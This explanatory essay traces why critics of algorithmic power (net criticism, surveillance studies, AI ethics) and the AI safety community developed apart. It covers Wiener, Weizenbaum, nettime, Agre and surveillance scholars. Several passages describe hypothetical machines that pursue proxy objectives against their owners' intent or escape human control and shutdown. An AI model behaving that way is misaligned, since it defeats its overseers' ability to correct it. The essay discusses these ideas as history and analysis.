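# Why critics of algorithmic power and the AI safety community developed separately

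## Who are the two communities, and did they ever belong together?

Since the 1990s, two groups have warned the public about computers, and for most of that time they have had little to do with each other. The first group, called "critics of algorithmic power" or "the critics" here, studies what computing systems allow some people to do to others. It includes essayists who attacked the business model of the early internet, sociologists of surveillance, and the researchers who now work on AI ethics. The second group works on AI safety and grew out of online futurist circles. Its members worry that AI systems will become so capable that people lose control of them.

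The two communities ask different questions about the same product. Suppose a company trains a large language model and sells it to employers, who use it to sift job applications. A critic of algorithmic power will ask who gains power over whom, including who chose the criteria, which applicants lose out, and whom a rejected applicant can complain to. A safety researcher will ask whether the company could still correct the model, or switch it off, if it or its successor could do far more than read CVs. Answering one question does little to settle the other, because a perfectly obedient model can still help a bigoted employer discriminate.

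### What the names cover

Net criticism is the essayistic and activist critique of internet culture and its business model that formed around the nettime mailing list from 1995. Surveillance studies is a social science field that examines the systematic collection and use of personal data to influence, manage or control people. AI ethics is a newer field concerned with discrimination, accountability, labour and other harms of AI systems already in use. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) also includes deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's carbon footprint. The field's main venues are two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society).

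AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems under control and on preventing catastrophic accidents or misuse. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. As Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers often express those intentions mathematically. The work is motivated by existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström considers this the field's defining concern. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the two literatures in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they took the ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences, but for safety they had to extend an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and individual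 researchers. Researchers often publish new safety work as preprints and blog posts.

People on both sides object to this vocabulary, with some reason. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects. They also object to "ethics", because longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now, is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Existential" also has two uses. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, recalls that at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, US vice president Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked whether that was not existential for her. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records that "alignment" sometimes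 counts as a third camp and sometimes as part of either ethics or safety.

The older labels, "near-term" for the critics' concerns and "long-term" for those of AI safety, have aged worst. Discrimination will not go away soon, as Bristow and colleagues observe, and AI that escapes control could do serious harm within a decade. Häggström wanted to drop the labels because by 2024 many leading experts thought the decisive breakthrough in AI might come before 2030.

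### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Both communities can claim Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He worked on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. According to Terrell Ward Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, he realised that cybernetics combined with digital computers would have enormous social and ethical consequences, and he began to write and lecture about them soon after the war.

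*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science*, is the text that reads most like AI safety. Wiener argued against the comfortable belief that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy from the record of earlier games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

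Wiener then turned to speed. He granted that people may be able to understand any machine in principle, but they may do so long after it has finished its task. Control depends on feedback, and a person who learns too late what the machine is doing cannot switch it off in time. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because he gets no information about where his limbs are.

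Wiener thought machines would do what people had specified rather than what they meant, which made lateness matter more. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity that bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game. If the rules for scoring a win differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country itself. He wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". Safety researchers today would call the bottle count a proxy objective, the measurable target that a system maximises in place of what its owner wants. Wiener's argument led him to a paradox about slavery, in which owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence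 and complete subservience do not go together.

Ten years earlier, Wiener had emphasised the threat to workers instead. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he called the automatic machine the exact economic equivalent of slave labour and argued that workers who compete with it must accept a slave's terms. He expected unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", but no such slump came in the ten to twenty years he gave the new machines to establish themselves. In a letter to the head of the United Auto Workers, which libcom reprints as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he refused to help in "selling labor down the river". He considered giving his ideas to an industrial group with an honest labour policy, but admitted that he knew of none both honest enough and strong enough to hold on to them.

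The book also describes a governing machine, a computer that would gather statistics on a whole population and use them to steer the state. Wiener took the idea from a French friar, Père Dubarle. He thought such a machine was "far too crude and imperfect" to take over, but he feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to tighten their hold on everyone else, which is almost exactly the critics' position. By 1960 he was writing that the dominance of the machine was coming nearer and nearer. This was not a clear change of sides, because the book already includes literal-minded genies, an image he applied to corporations and armies as readily as to computers. He seems to have regarded these dangers as one problem.

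The other ancestor is Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He spent much of his later career arguing against what people wanted to do with such programs. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review from the time, describes the purpose of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as showing that there are things computers ought not to do and research that people ought not to carry out. His argument relies on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can eventually write a program for, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on things like emotion and compassion. Weizenbaum thought that people acquire some of this only by having a human body, and some only from "having been treated as human beings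 by other human beings" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

His examples, which the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do* lists, were court cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning. His objection did not depend on machines making mistakes. He would have wanted a computer judge out of the courtroom even if it were accurate, obedient and easy to switch off, so solving alignment would not have satisfied him. He also denied that the computer had brought a revolution. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him as writing that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" pressures already at work in society.

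The later communities drew unevenly on Wiener and Weizenbaum. Wang traces the existential-risk idea of safety to Wiener's 1960 article, which discussed learning machines, understanding that comes too late and badly specified purposes. These are still the field's main themes. The critics took up Wiener's ideas on labour and power. In a 1988 introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Steve Heims, a physicist turned historian of science, proposed asking of any new machine "who reaps a benefit from it?" and named Weizenbaum among those who continued Wiener's work. Weizenbaum's influence was almost entirely on the critics, and the histories of AI safety by Wang and by Bo and colleagues leave him out. Yet one of his reasons for keeping computers out of certain decisions was that nobody could understand large AI programs any longer, a problem safety researchers work on today.

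The safety side did not abandon the question of power entirely either. Bristow and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, report a worry among alignment researchers that powerful people will use advanced AI against everyone else. Wiener had said much the same about the governing machine.

### Was there one community to split?

Writers who notice the distance between the critics and AI safety like to call it a split or a schism. The linguist Emily Bender objected in July 2023, in a post with the title *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. A schism happens when one body breaks in two, and on this view there never was one body. Bender has since gone further. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, and follows how people have used the idea to allocate resources and organise their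 view of the world. If that is right, the critics and the safety researchers do not even share an object of study. (The article's keywords include labour, power and the "Eliza effect", the habit of crediting a program with understanding, so Weizenbaum has not lost his heirs.)

Bender is largely right about the history, and people who want the two sides to cooperate concede this. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. They trace alignment to mid-century problems in control theory, which a close-knit community concerned with existential risk later took up. They add that in many cases the two groups have never engaged substantially with each other. Bo and colleagues do find common roots in technology ethics, social studies of technology and safety engineering, and they date the formal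 beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s. But a list of disciplines that both fields could draw on is weak evidence of a common past, since fields with the same sources may never have had contact.

Wiener's own career supports this. According to Heims, he avoided money from government and business, resigned from the National Academy of Sciences and joined no political or philosophical group. Most of his scientific colleagues thought his social views eccentric at best. He held both concerns himself, but there was no institution to pass them on together.

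Bristow and colleagues also cite Bender's post for harsher claims, including that the alignment community's concerns are rooted in eugenics and contain nothing of value. These claims do not follow from the point about history, and the one about eugenics is too sweeping if it covers every worry about control. Wiener came to that worry through feedback engineering and checkers programs, while he was also worried about the auto workers. A field with objectionable origins can also still develop in valuable directions, as Bristow and colleagues say in reply to such arguments.

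The two communities work on overlapping subjects. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, months before taking a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, believed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Aaronson then discovered that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who says his own sympathies are with the safety side, calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis" and finds the continuity most obvious in research on language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared worries about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. According to Bristow and colleagues, people on both sides support many of the same policies and think that technology companies seldom take responsibility seriously.

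This is consistent with Bender's history, since groups that were always separate can still end up working on the same problems. But they differ in more than emphasis. Bristow and colleagues trace the quarrel partly to a disagreement about facts. They say alignment researchers generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous agents beyond anyone's control, while AI ethicists mostly think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Häggström himself treats whether existential risk is real as a core issue between them. People who disagree about that will also disagree about what is urgent and what to fund, even if they work on many of the same topics.

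Bristow and colleagues nevertheless call the two camps a false binary. They are criticizing two caricatures that became familiar after the open letters of 2023, the ethicist who sees only social causes and dismisses AI progress as hype, and the alignment researcher who sees only a technical puzzle and believes the hype. Real opinions vary along many more lines. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether companies should release their models openly, and whether the concentration of power in AI firms is undemocratic. Their answers may correlate with their camp, but plenty of people combine them in ways that fit neither caricature, and both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. It is harder to say how many people sit outside the two camps, since Bristow and colleagues drew heavily on press articles,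 blogs and social media, and knew of no comprehensive map of opinion.

The two names work best as ideal types, the sociologist's term for deliberately simplified pictures used for comparison. They simplify the critics most. Häggström, like Bristow and colleagues, compares AI safety with AI ethics alone, which leaves out the net critics and the surveillance scholars, whose subjects were the internet and personal data. The names also fit individual researchers badly. Häggström hoped for years to work in both fields, but ended up teaching and sitting on committees in one while publishing in the other. Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers for their main research area rather than making them choose between safety and ethics, because some disciplines fall outside both. Thirty-two chose technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (the study of the machine together with the people and rules around it),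 25 governance and 10 normative questions.

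## What did the net critics of the 1990s and 2000s think was wrong?

The net critics were attacking Silicon Valley more than twenty years before the first FAccT conference. They thought companies were turning a public network into private property, and that a set of beliefs popular in California made this look like liberation. Some Californians also expected machines to outgrow humanity, which the net critics mostly treated as another symptom of the same beliefs.

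### A mailing list against *Wired*

In the spring of 1995, activists, artists and writers met for three days in a Venice theatre, where Geert Lovink, a Dutch media theorist, and Pit Schultz proposed an email list called nettime. Schultz sent one of its first messages that June. *Specter in the Machine* (Malmgren 2020) explains that the US government's internet backbone had closed a few months earlier, and that companies such as Amazon and Netscape were racing to make money online. *Wired*, a San Francisco magazine founded in 1993, presented all this as the dawn of a more democratic world, and nettime was for people who didn't believe it.

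The net critics were comfortable with computers. Lovink came from the Amsterdam squatters' movement, and in an interview with Schafer (2018) he recalled that his friends used databases in the early 1980s to map housing speculators and trace neo-fascist groups. He also helped found Amsterdam's Digital City, a public-access network that the city funded at first. Nettime's subscribers included programmers and designers as well as artists, activists and researchers. Most lived in Europe, and Nettime's *Nothing Is Spectacular If You Aren’t Part of It*, the introduction to an anthology of the list's writing, adds that the American contingent was stronger in New York than on the West Coast. The list therefore had few readers on the West Coast, the place it wrote about most.

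Members of nettime posted essays, and others answered, forwarded and extended them, a practice they called "collaborative text filtering". Editors then collected some of the results in printed readers. Festivals and cultural organisations provided small amounts of money, and the group described itself as a parasite on art events. In 1997 the Documenta exhibition in Kassel hosted its members and allied networks for three months. By November 1998 nettime had 850 subscribers. The editors conceded that the common description of the group as a white, Eurocentric boys' club was true "to a certain degree".

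In a lecture in Tokyo in December 1996, Lovink set out the group's aims. In *From Speculative Media Theory To Net Criticism*, Lovink (1996) argued that net criticism should work from inside the network, develop criteria for judging its politics, economics, aesthetics and architecture, and build working models, such as free public access. Net criticism was concerned with the present and, in Lovink's words, "is not predicting some future". This was a sensible reply to *Wired*, which promoted a vision of the future, but it also excluded the kind of question that safety researchers ask, which is usually about machines that nobody has built yet.

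### The Californian Ideology

The best-known text from this circle is *The Californian Ideology*, by Barbrook and Cameron of the Hypermedia Research Centre at the University of Westminster, first published in the London magazine *Mute* in September 1995. It begins in May 1969, when Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against hippies who had occupied People's Park near the Berkeley campus. One man died and 128 other people needed hospital treatment. Barbrook and Cameron set out to explain why, less than thirty years later, the heirs of the hippies and of Reagan wanted much the same future for computers.

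Barbrook and Cameron explained this through the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who had predicted that electronic media would by themselves break the power of big business and big government. Some hippies expected this to create an "electronic agora" where everyone could speak without censorship. From the 1970s, writers on the right turned the prediction into an electronic marketplace where anyone could become an entrepreneur. The two visions conflict because a public forum and an unregulated market need different rules and have different owners. But both depended on technological determinism, the belief that technology determines what society becomes. If technology would lead to freedom anyway, nobody had to choose between the two. Hostility to the state also united their supporters, though the left hated it for funding the military and the right for interfering in markets.

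This ideology appealed to what Barbrook and Cameron called the "virtual class", the engineers, programmers and media workers of the West Coast. These workers had good pay and unusual freedom at work, but they were on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of another one. Barbrook and Cameron thought the ideology let these workers feel like rebels while accepting the market's discipline.

Much of the essay deals with what the believers left out, such as public money. The British government put £17,470 into Charles Babbage's Difference Engine (which Barbrook and Cameron generously call the first computer), IBM built its first programmable digital computer at the request of the US Defense Department, and the internet depended almost completely on the federal government for twenty years. Unpaid hobbyists wrote many of its key programs. France was a counterexample to the free-market story, because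 its state telephone company created a mass online service, Minitel, in the 1980s by giving away terminals.

The ideology also left out the non-union workers in Silicon Valley's unhealthy chip factories, and the poor districts that telephone companies declined to connect. Race was a factor in both. *Wired*'s contributors liked to invoke a "Jeffersonian democracy" online, and Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that Thomas Jefferson owned nearly 200 people. He fitted his house with gadgets such as a dumb waiter, which brought food up from the kitchen without his having to see the slaves who sent it.

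The essay then traces the dream of artificial intelligence to affluent white Californians, who depended on poorer, darker-skinned people and feared their revolt, and so wanted a mechanical servant, "a strong and loyal slave". Wiener had used the same comparison, but he worried that an intelligent slave would not stay loyal. Barbrook and Cameron dismissed the dream because, they wrote, technology can store or amplify labour but can never remove the need for people to invent, build and maintain the machines. They gave no technical argument for this claim about what machines will be able to do. It mattered a great deal, though, because if machines will always need human labour, the only masters and slaves worth worrying about are human.

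*Afterlives of the Californian Ideology* (Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider, 2023) summarises several replies to Barbrook and Cameron's essay that *Mute* printed. Louis Rossetto, the editor of *Wired*, called the essay a "Marxist/Fabian kneejerk" and argued that technology becomes affordable only because rich people buy it early at high prices. Jeffrey Kaplan, a veteran of the Bay Area counterculture, objected that technological utopianism had hardly defined it. The game designer Celia Pearce accepted the general diagnosis but thought Barbrook and Cameron had ignored the personal risks that people in the industry took. Hepp and colleagues find parts of the essay exaggerated, but its history has stood up well. They note that the historian Fred Turner later documented the route from the counterculture to Silicon Valley in much more detail.

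The net critics had less success proposing a remedy. Malmgren thinks nettime's subscribers never moved from a shared dislike of *Wired* to a shared programme. Barbrook tried to supply one in his 1999 essay "Cyber-Communism", where he claimed that ordinary users were already leaving capitalism behind by giving things away online. Other subscribers mocked him for it, reasonably, since he was now relying on the determinism he had attacked four years earlier.

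### Believers in machine transcendence

Barbrook and Cameron twice mention the "Extropian cult". The Extropians were a group of Californian futurists. According to *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), they wanted to push every technology forward as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that the Extropians fantasised about leaving the body behind to become living machines. They explained this as a wish to make social privilege immortal, and didn't discuss whether anyone could become such a machine.

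Mark Dery, a New York critic, wrote a book about such beliefs, *Escape Velocity* (1996), and called them "a theology of the ejector seat". *Building a Progressive, Pragmatic Futurism* (Lovink, 1996), an interview published on nettime, applied the phrase to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and called them "prophets of Tomorrowland". Someone who expects to eject has little reason to repair the plane. Dery wanted to bring the conversation about technology back to "the noisy, dirty here and now".

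Lovink asked how seriously Dery took the Extropians and the free-market futurists of *Wired*. Dery answered that he took such people as seriously as the powerful did, and that an idea deserved attention if corporations planned around it or lobbyists wrote it into law. That is a reasonable test of an idea's influence, but not of its truth. In 1996 few companies were planning for machines smarter than people, so by Dery's standard the possibility deserved little attention.

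Dery did check feasibility once. The performance artist Stelarc claimed that the human body was obsolete and proposed to upgrade it with machinery. Lovink complained that Dery had psychoanalyzed this idea by quoting Richard Restak, a neuropsychiatrist. Dery replied that he had consulted Restak mainly about the "nuts-and-bolts feasibility" of the upgrades, which as far as he knew no critic had ever examined, and that Restak had rejected them on technical and medical grounds. Net critics could therefore ask a specialist a technical question when they wanted to. The book also contains arguments against Moravec. *Countering cyber desire*, a review in RealTime, finds them persuasive but describes their target as self-deluding utopianism rather than a forecast.

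Paulina Borsook, a former contributor to *Wired*, criticized "technolibertarianism" in *Cyberselfish* (2000). She described it as the political creed of people who glorify individual liberty and want government out of the way, although government had helped their industry grow. She told Perkins, in *Geek Critique*, that it was "more of a religion than anything else". Wendy Grossman, in *Bullied nerds exact financial revenge*, accepted this description but complained that Borsook never quite proved that the creed had spread beyond the technology corridor between San Jose and Seattle. Two years later, Lovink still called techno-libertarianism the "prime object of net criticism" in his doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Critical Internet Culture (1994-2001)*, published as Lovink (2009).

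The critics had good reasons to read these beliefs as ideology. Many of the claims were too vague to check. The internet activist John Perry Barlow expected a planetary mind to "come alive" once the number of people online matched the number of neurons in a brain, and Dery was right to ridicule the idea. The Extropians combined their hopes for machines with a hatred of government. But comparing these beliefs to religion put Barlow's planetary mind in the same category as the claim that engineers will one day build machines more capable than people. That is at least a claim about engineering, and it may turn out to be right even if some rich Californians believe it for self-serving reasons.

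The habit also gave the net critics little reason to ask whether intelligent machines would obey their owners. They saw machine intelligence as a rich man's fantasy of perfect servants, and assumed that the owners would stay in charge. Safety researchers later made this assumption their main subject.

### Phil Agre, the critic who knew AI from inside

Phil Agre could have brought the two communities together. He earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and then became a social scientist. Agre (1997) described this change in a chapter on what he called "critical technical practice". For five years his stipend came from the Hertz Foundation, which a conservative patriot had endowed to support military research. The foundation's officers did not mind his politics, and he used some of the money to read philosophy and literary theory.

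AI researchers at the time explained most behaviour as planning, which means working out a sequence of steps and then carrying them out. Agre doubted that people live this way. For a couple of years he filled notebooks with exact accounts of how he washed dishes and took out the rubbish, and concluded that everyday activity is largely improvised, in constant interaction with familiar surroundings. His fellow student David Chapman, with some help from Agre, then wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by deciding what to do afresh at each moment.

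When Agre explained the philosophy behind this to his colleagues, they told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that beat everyone else's. He thought this was much less fair than it sounded. AI researchers used the word "planning" both for a specific kind of algorithm and for any orderly behaviour, so they could dismiss whatever he built as just another planner. They were asking him to state his disagreement in terms that could not express it. But he admitted they were partly right, because Pengi had an overhead view of its world, as if on a map, which was one of the unrealistic conventions he had wanted to escape.

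Other researchers widely cited the Pengi paper and came to accept its approach as one style of AI among several, but they mostly ignored Agre's criticism. Agre suspected that the approach's acceptance had something to do with the US military, which had begun to want autonomous robots for the battlefield and needed programs that could cope with surprises.

Agre's practical proposal was that a critic who thinks a research programme rests on a false idea of human life should work out what trouble that idea ought to cause in a working system, then look for it. Researchers can use any trouble the critic finds to rethink their assumptions. If the critic finds none, they should ask whether vague language or a convenient experiment has hidden it. Agre doesn't explain when the critic should accept that the assumption was fine, which is a gap in the proposal. He thought it destructive to invoke philosophy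 from outside as an authority, and regretted having pushed Heidegger on colleagues who didn't want him. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, judges that Agre's lasting contribution was this demand for self-criticism, more than any workable AI built on Heidegger.

Agre also reported fairly why his former colleagues expected to succeed. They reasoned that people are physical things, however complicated, so nothing in principle prevents engineers from building something that does what people do. This argument does not depend on libertarianism or a fear of the poor. Neither Barbrook and Cameron's remark about who maintains the machines nor a comparison with religion rebuts it.

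Agre's best-known idea among critics comes from 1994. *Surveillance and capture* contrasted two ways of thinking about privacy. In the surveillance model, someone watches, like Big Brother or the secret police. In the capture model, an organisation rearranges what people do so that computers can track it as it happens. For example, a courier firm that wants a live record of its deliveries might divide the job into steps that software can register, then require drivers to scan a code at each one. Nobody needs to spy on the drivers, because the work itself now produces the data. Agre (2001) described the model as a reconstruction of traditional systems analysis, the routine study of a workplace that comes before new software. On this account, an ordinary office project can extend control over people without sinister intent.

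The capture model and the criticism of AI seem to come from the same observation. Designers describe human activity in terms a computer can handle, then forget that the description is their own. In a laboratory this gives them a poor theory of everyday life, and in a workplace it can force employees to fit their work to the theory.

Agre knew how AI researchers thought and had a theory of power that the critics could use, but he never brought the two groups together. By 1997 he was writing that the middle way between engineering and critique was probably no longer his own path. His work did reach the Nettime mailing list, where a subscriber forwarded his essay *Yesterday's tomorrow* (1998), on how Americans were giving up their utopian picture of cyberspace. Another, on state surveillance in two films (1999), followed. In these essays he appears as a writer on the internet and privacy, with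 little sign that he had built Pengi. He left his post at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2009 and, according to Wikiwand's *Philip Agre*, withdrew from public life.

Agre could have given the critics a way to argue with engineers, but he was less likely to have given them the safety researchers' worry. In 1997 he complained that AI had stalled, and he did not consider in his chapter what might happen if it advanced and people lost control of the results.

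### From solutionism to AGI

Lovink (2015), in *Re-introducing Californian cyber critic Paulina Borsook*, counts Borsook and Agre among California's first net critics, a decade before writers such as Evgeny Morozov brought the genre to a mass audience. Morozov's 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* criticised "solutionism". As Hepp and colleagues quote him, solutionists recast complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions", or as processes that the right algorithm can optimise. His criticism overlaps with Wiener's bottle factory example, but Morozov blamed the people who had decided that a number was an adequate measure.

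In June 2023 he turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In a *New York Times* essay, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, he called belief in AGI "A.G.I.-ism" and treated it as an offshoot of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should organise as much of life as possible. He argued that investors would want their profits and that governments would use the technology to soften problems they ought to fix. He may well be right, but that is no reason to worry less about control, since a company under pressure for profit is also the most likely to cut its safety tests short.

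Nettime is still running. On 13 June 2026 Lovink posted an interview with Anna-Verena Nosthoff, a media theorist at the University of Oldenburg, about her history of the criticism of cybernetics. A subscriber, Gary (2026), quoted it at length in a reply. Lovink wrote of an "AI onslaught" and dismissed the recent funding for AI ethics as "powerless", so he doesn't seem to see that field as continuing his work. Nosthoff agreed that ethics committees would not solve the structural problems. She sympathised with movements that refuse AI and with people protesting against new data centres.

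She also wanted scholars to trace the stories that circulate among effective altruists, who use evidence and expected-value reasoning to decide where money and careers do the most good. She said talk of superintelligence had changed their movement's priorities and helped shape AI regulation. Dery held a similar view thirty years earlier, that a belief about machines deserves study because it has reached people with power.

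Lovink told Nosthoff that she had done well to keep the "knowledge" part of machine learning out of her book, then asked how she defended that choice amid the excitement about language models. She answered with history, tracing today's AI back to Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor and the neural networks of the 1940s, and noted that the investor Marc Andreessen likes to cite the same precursors. Later she described many current forms of AI as "ineffective", a claim about capability that fits the strongest models of 2026 badly. Lovink did not challenge it and went on to ask about the militarisation of society.

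## How did the study of surveillance lead to research on algorithmic harm?

Lovink may not regard AI ethics as continuing his work, but the field also has origins outside nettime. While nettime's members were arguing about *Wired*, a scattered group of sociologists and communication scholars was studying the records that banks, shops, police forces and welfare offices keep on people. They wanted to know how these records let organisations treat people differently, often without those people noticing. In the 2010s computer scientists began to measure these differences in treatment, and much of today's research on algorithmic harm came from combining the two lines of work.

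### The people who studied files

In *Private Lives and Public Surveillance* (1973), the sociologist James Rule imagined a "total surveillance society" and compared real societies with it. According to Lyon's *How did we get here?* (2007), Rule showed that surveillance was as visible in the credit card business as in the government offices that license drivers, but this insight was slow to catch on. Gary Marx, another American sociologist, introduced the phrase "surveillance society" in 1985, when he warned that computers were breaking down one of the last barriers to total social control.

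Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, focused on surveillance by companies in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993) because, as he told Solove in *Oscar Gandy Interview*, most of the literature at the time dealt with governments. David Lyon, a sociologist at Queen's University in Canada, published *The Electronic Eye* a year later. Fussey (2022) recalls in *Seeing Surveillance* that Lyon's book and Marx's study of undercover policing were the only two texts that stood out when he came to the subject in the late 1990s.

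In spring 2000, the criminologist Clive Norris hosted a workshop at the University of Hull, and the idea of a journal took shape over drinks afterwards. *Surveillance & Society* appeared in 2002 and was free to read from the start. The Surveillance Studies Network, a British charity that owns the journal, followed in 2006. Unpaid academics kept both going, with some help from a Canadian research council. By then, they had far more to study than anyone at the workshop could have expected, because of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

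Surveillance studies now had a journal, a conference every two years and a supply of doctoral students, all of which Wiener had lacked. Its concepts could therefore reach people who had never met its founders.

### From the watchtower to the database

The field's oldest image is the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century, with cells arranged around a central watchtower. Prisoners would never know whether the guard was looking at them, so they would behave as if he always was. Michel Foucault made the panopticon a metaphor for modern power in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). A street camera can work the same way, because the people below cannot tell whether anyone is watching the screen. Lyon's *Surveillance, Power and Everyday Life* repeats a 2004 estimate that Britain had more than four million cameras in public places.

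The panopticon metaphor fits databases less well. A watchtower disciplines only people who know about it, and few shoppers think about their purchase records. Foucault's prison also keeps people inside to control them, while Lyon points out that modern surveillance often keeps people out, for example by sorting migrants into "desirable" and "undesirable". Fussey reports that by 2006 the Canadian sociologist Kevin Haggerty had had "enough" of the panopticon. Other scholars still kept coining words ending in "-opticon".

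In 1986 Roger Clarke, an Australian computer scientist, coined the word "dataveillance" for the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate (Clarke, *Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page*). His example was electronic funds transfer, then new, which let a supermarket debit a shopper's bank account at the till. This saved the shopper time, but it also created a record that a computer could search. Such records made it possible to monitor people without the two-way television of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *Information technology and dataveillance* (Clarke, 1988) set out the argument in a leading computing magazine, so computer scientists could read it long before many of them took up the subject.

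Clarke (1993), in *Profiling*, then described how an organisation finds suspects or customers in such records. It infers the characteristics of a class of people from past experience, then searches its files for individuals who fit. For example, the US tax service had used profiling to predict which returns would be worth auditing. Clarke thought cultural, racial and gender bias was inevitable, and gave three reasons. Police arrested Aboriginal people in Australia, and Black and Latino people in the United States, at higher rates than white people. Agencies held more data on the poor, who applied for benefits more often. The people who wrote profiles also had theories about which kinds of people misbehave.

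Researchers would now call much of this biased training data. But Clarke could test almost none of it. Australian agencies had cited exemption clauses in response to his earlier requests for information, and he admitted relying largely on anecdotes, unofficial information and reasoning about what the technology could do.

Gandy's book is about what such profiles do to people. Crawford (2022), in *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort*, summarises the "sort" as identifying people, classifying them and assessing their worth. Gandy insisted that "classification always includes an assessment, whether expressed or not". Clarke's article gives an example from other researchers, who called it "electronic redlining". A company recognises calls from a poor neighbourhood by their telephone exchange and sends them to a long queue or a busy signal. The callers don't know that the company has judged their neighbourhood.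 The company has not exposed any secrets either, so a complaint about privacy would not address the unequal treatment.

Lyon's broader term for this is social sorting, the use of personal data to put people in categories that determine how they are treated. The idea shifted scholars' attention from who knows something about a person to what they do with it. According to Virgilio's *A Turn to Gandy From Inside The Panoptic Sort* (2022), Gandy cared less about privacy than about categories that people find hard or impossible to escape. Later books on automated discrimination, such as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Virginia Eubanks' *Automating Inequality*, built on his work.

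In 2000 Haggerty and Ericson argued in "The surveillant assemblage" that surveillance systems that used to be separate were converging. These systems turn a person into streams of data and put the streams together elsewhere as a "data double", which organisations then deal with in place of the person. At an airport, for example, passengers pass through checks that draw on the airline's ticketing and frequent-flyer records and the state's passport and immigration data. This system has no central tower, and scrapping any single part would not stop the rest.

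Haggerty and Ericson thought the assemblage was flattening old hierarchies because it also watched people who had once felt beyond surveillance. Simone Browne, a scholar of Black studies at the University of Texas at Austin, replied in effect that it still burdens some people far more than others. She uses the term "racial baggage" for the extra burden that race places on some travelers at the airport. In *The Surveillance of Blackness*, an interview with Garcia-Rojas, she complained that surveillance studies tended to omit Blackness or treat it as an add-on.

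Browne (2015), in *Dark Matters*, went back to slavery to correct this. Her best-known case is New York's eighteenth-century lantern laws, which required enslaved Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people to carry a lit lantern after sunset unless a white person accompanied them. Any white person could stop someone who had no light. Bentham's design made all prisoners equally visible, whereas these laws forced people to be visible because of their race. Browne connects the laws to stop-and-frisk policing and to the floodlights that the city's police now shine on some housing projects, though the resemblance does not show that today's practices descend from the laws. It is easier to defend her more general point that racial surveillance is older than computers, so no programming error can have caused it.

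### Surveillance capitalism and the missing state

Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School brought the subject to a far larger public. She described "surveillance capitalism" in *Big Other* (Zuboff, 2015) and then in a book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Her main case is Google. According to her article in *New Labor Forum* (Zuboff, 2019), the company at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. When the dot-com bust of 2001 made its investors impatient, Google began to use the records to match advertisements to users. Zuboff calls data beyond what the service needs "behavioural surplus". Google used this surplus to predict what people would do and sold advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

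In Zuboff's account, Google's users are a source of raw material rather than its customers or its product. She also thinks companies have plenty of privacy, because they have taken over the right to decide what to disclose. She therefore rejects the usual complaint that privacy is disappearing.

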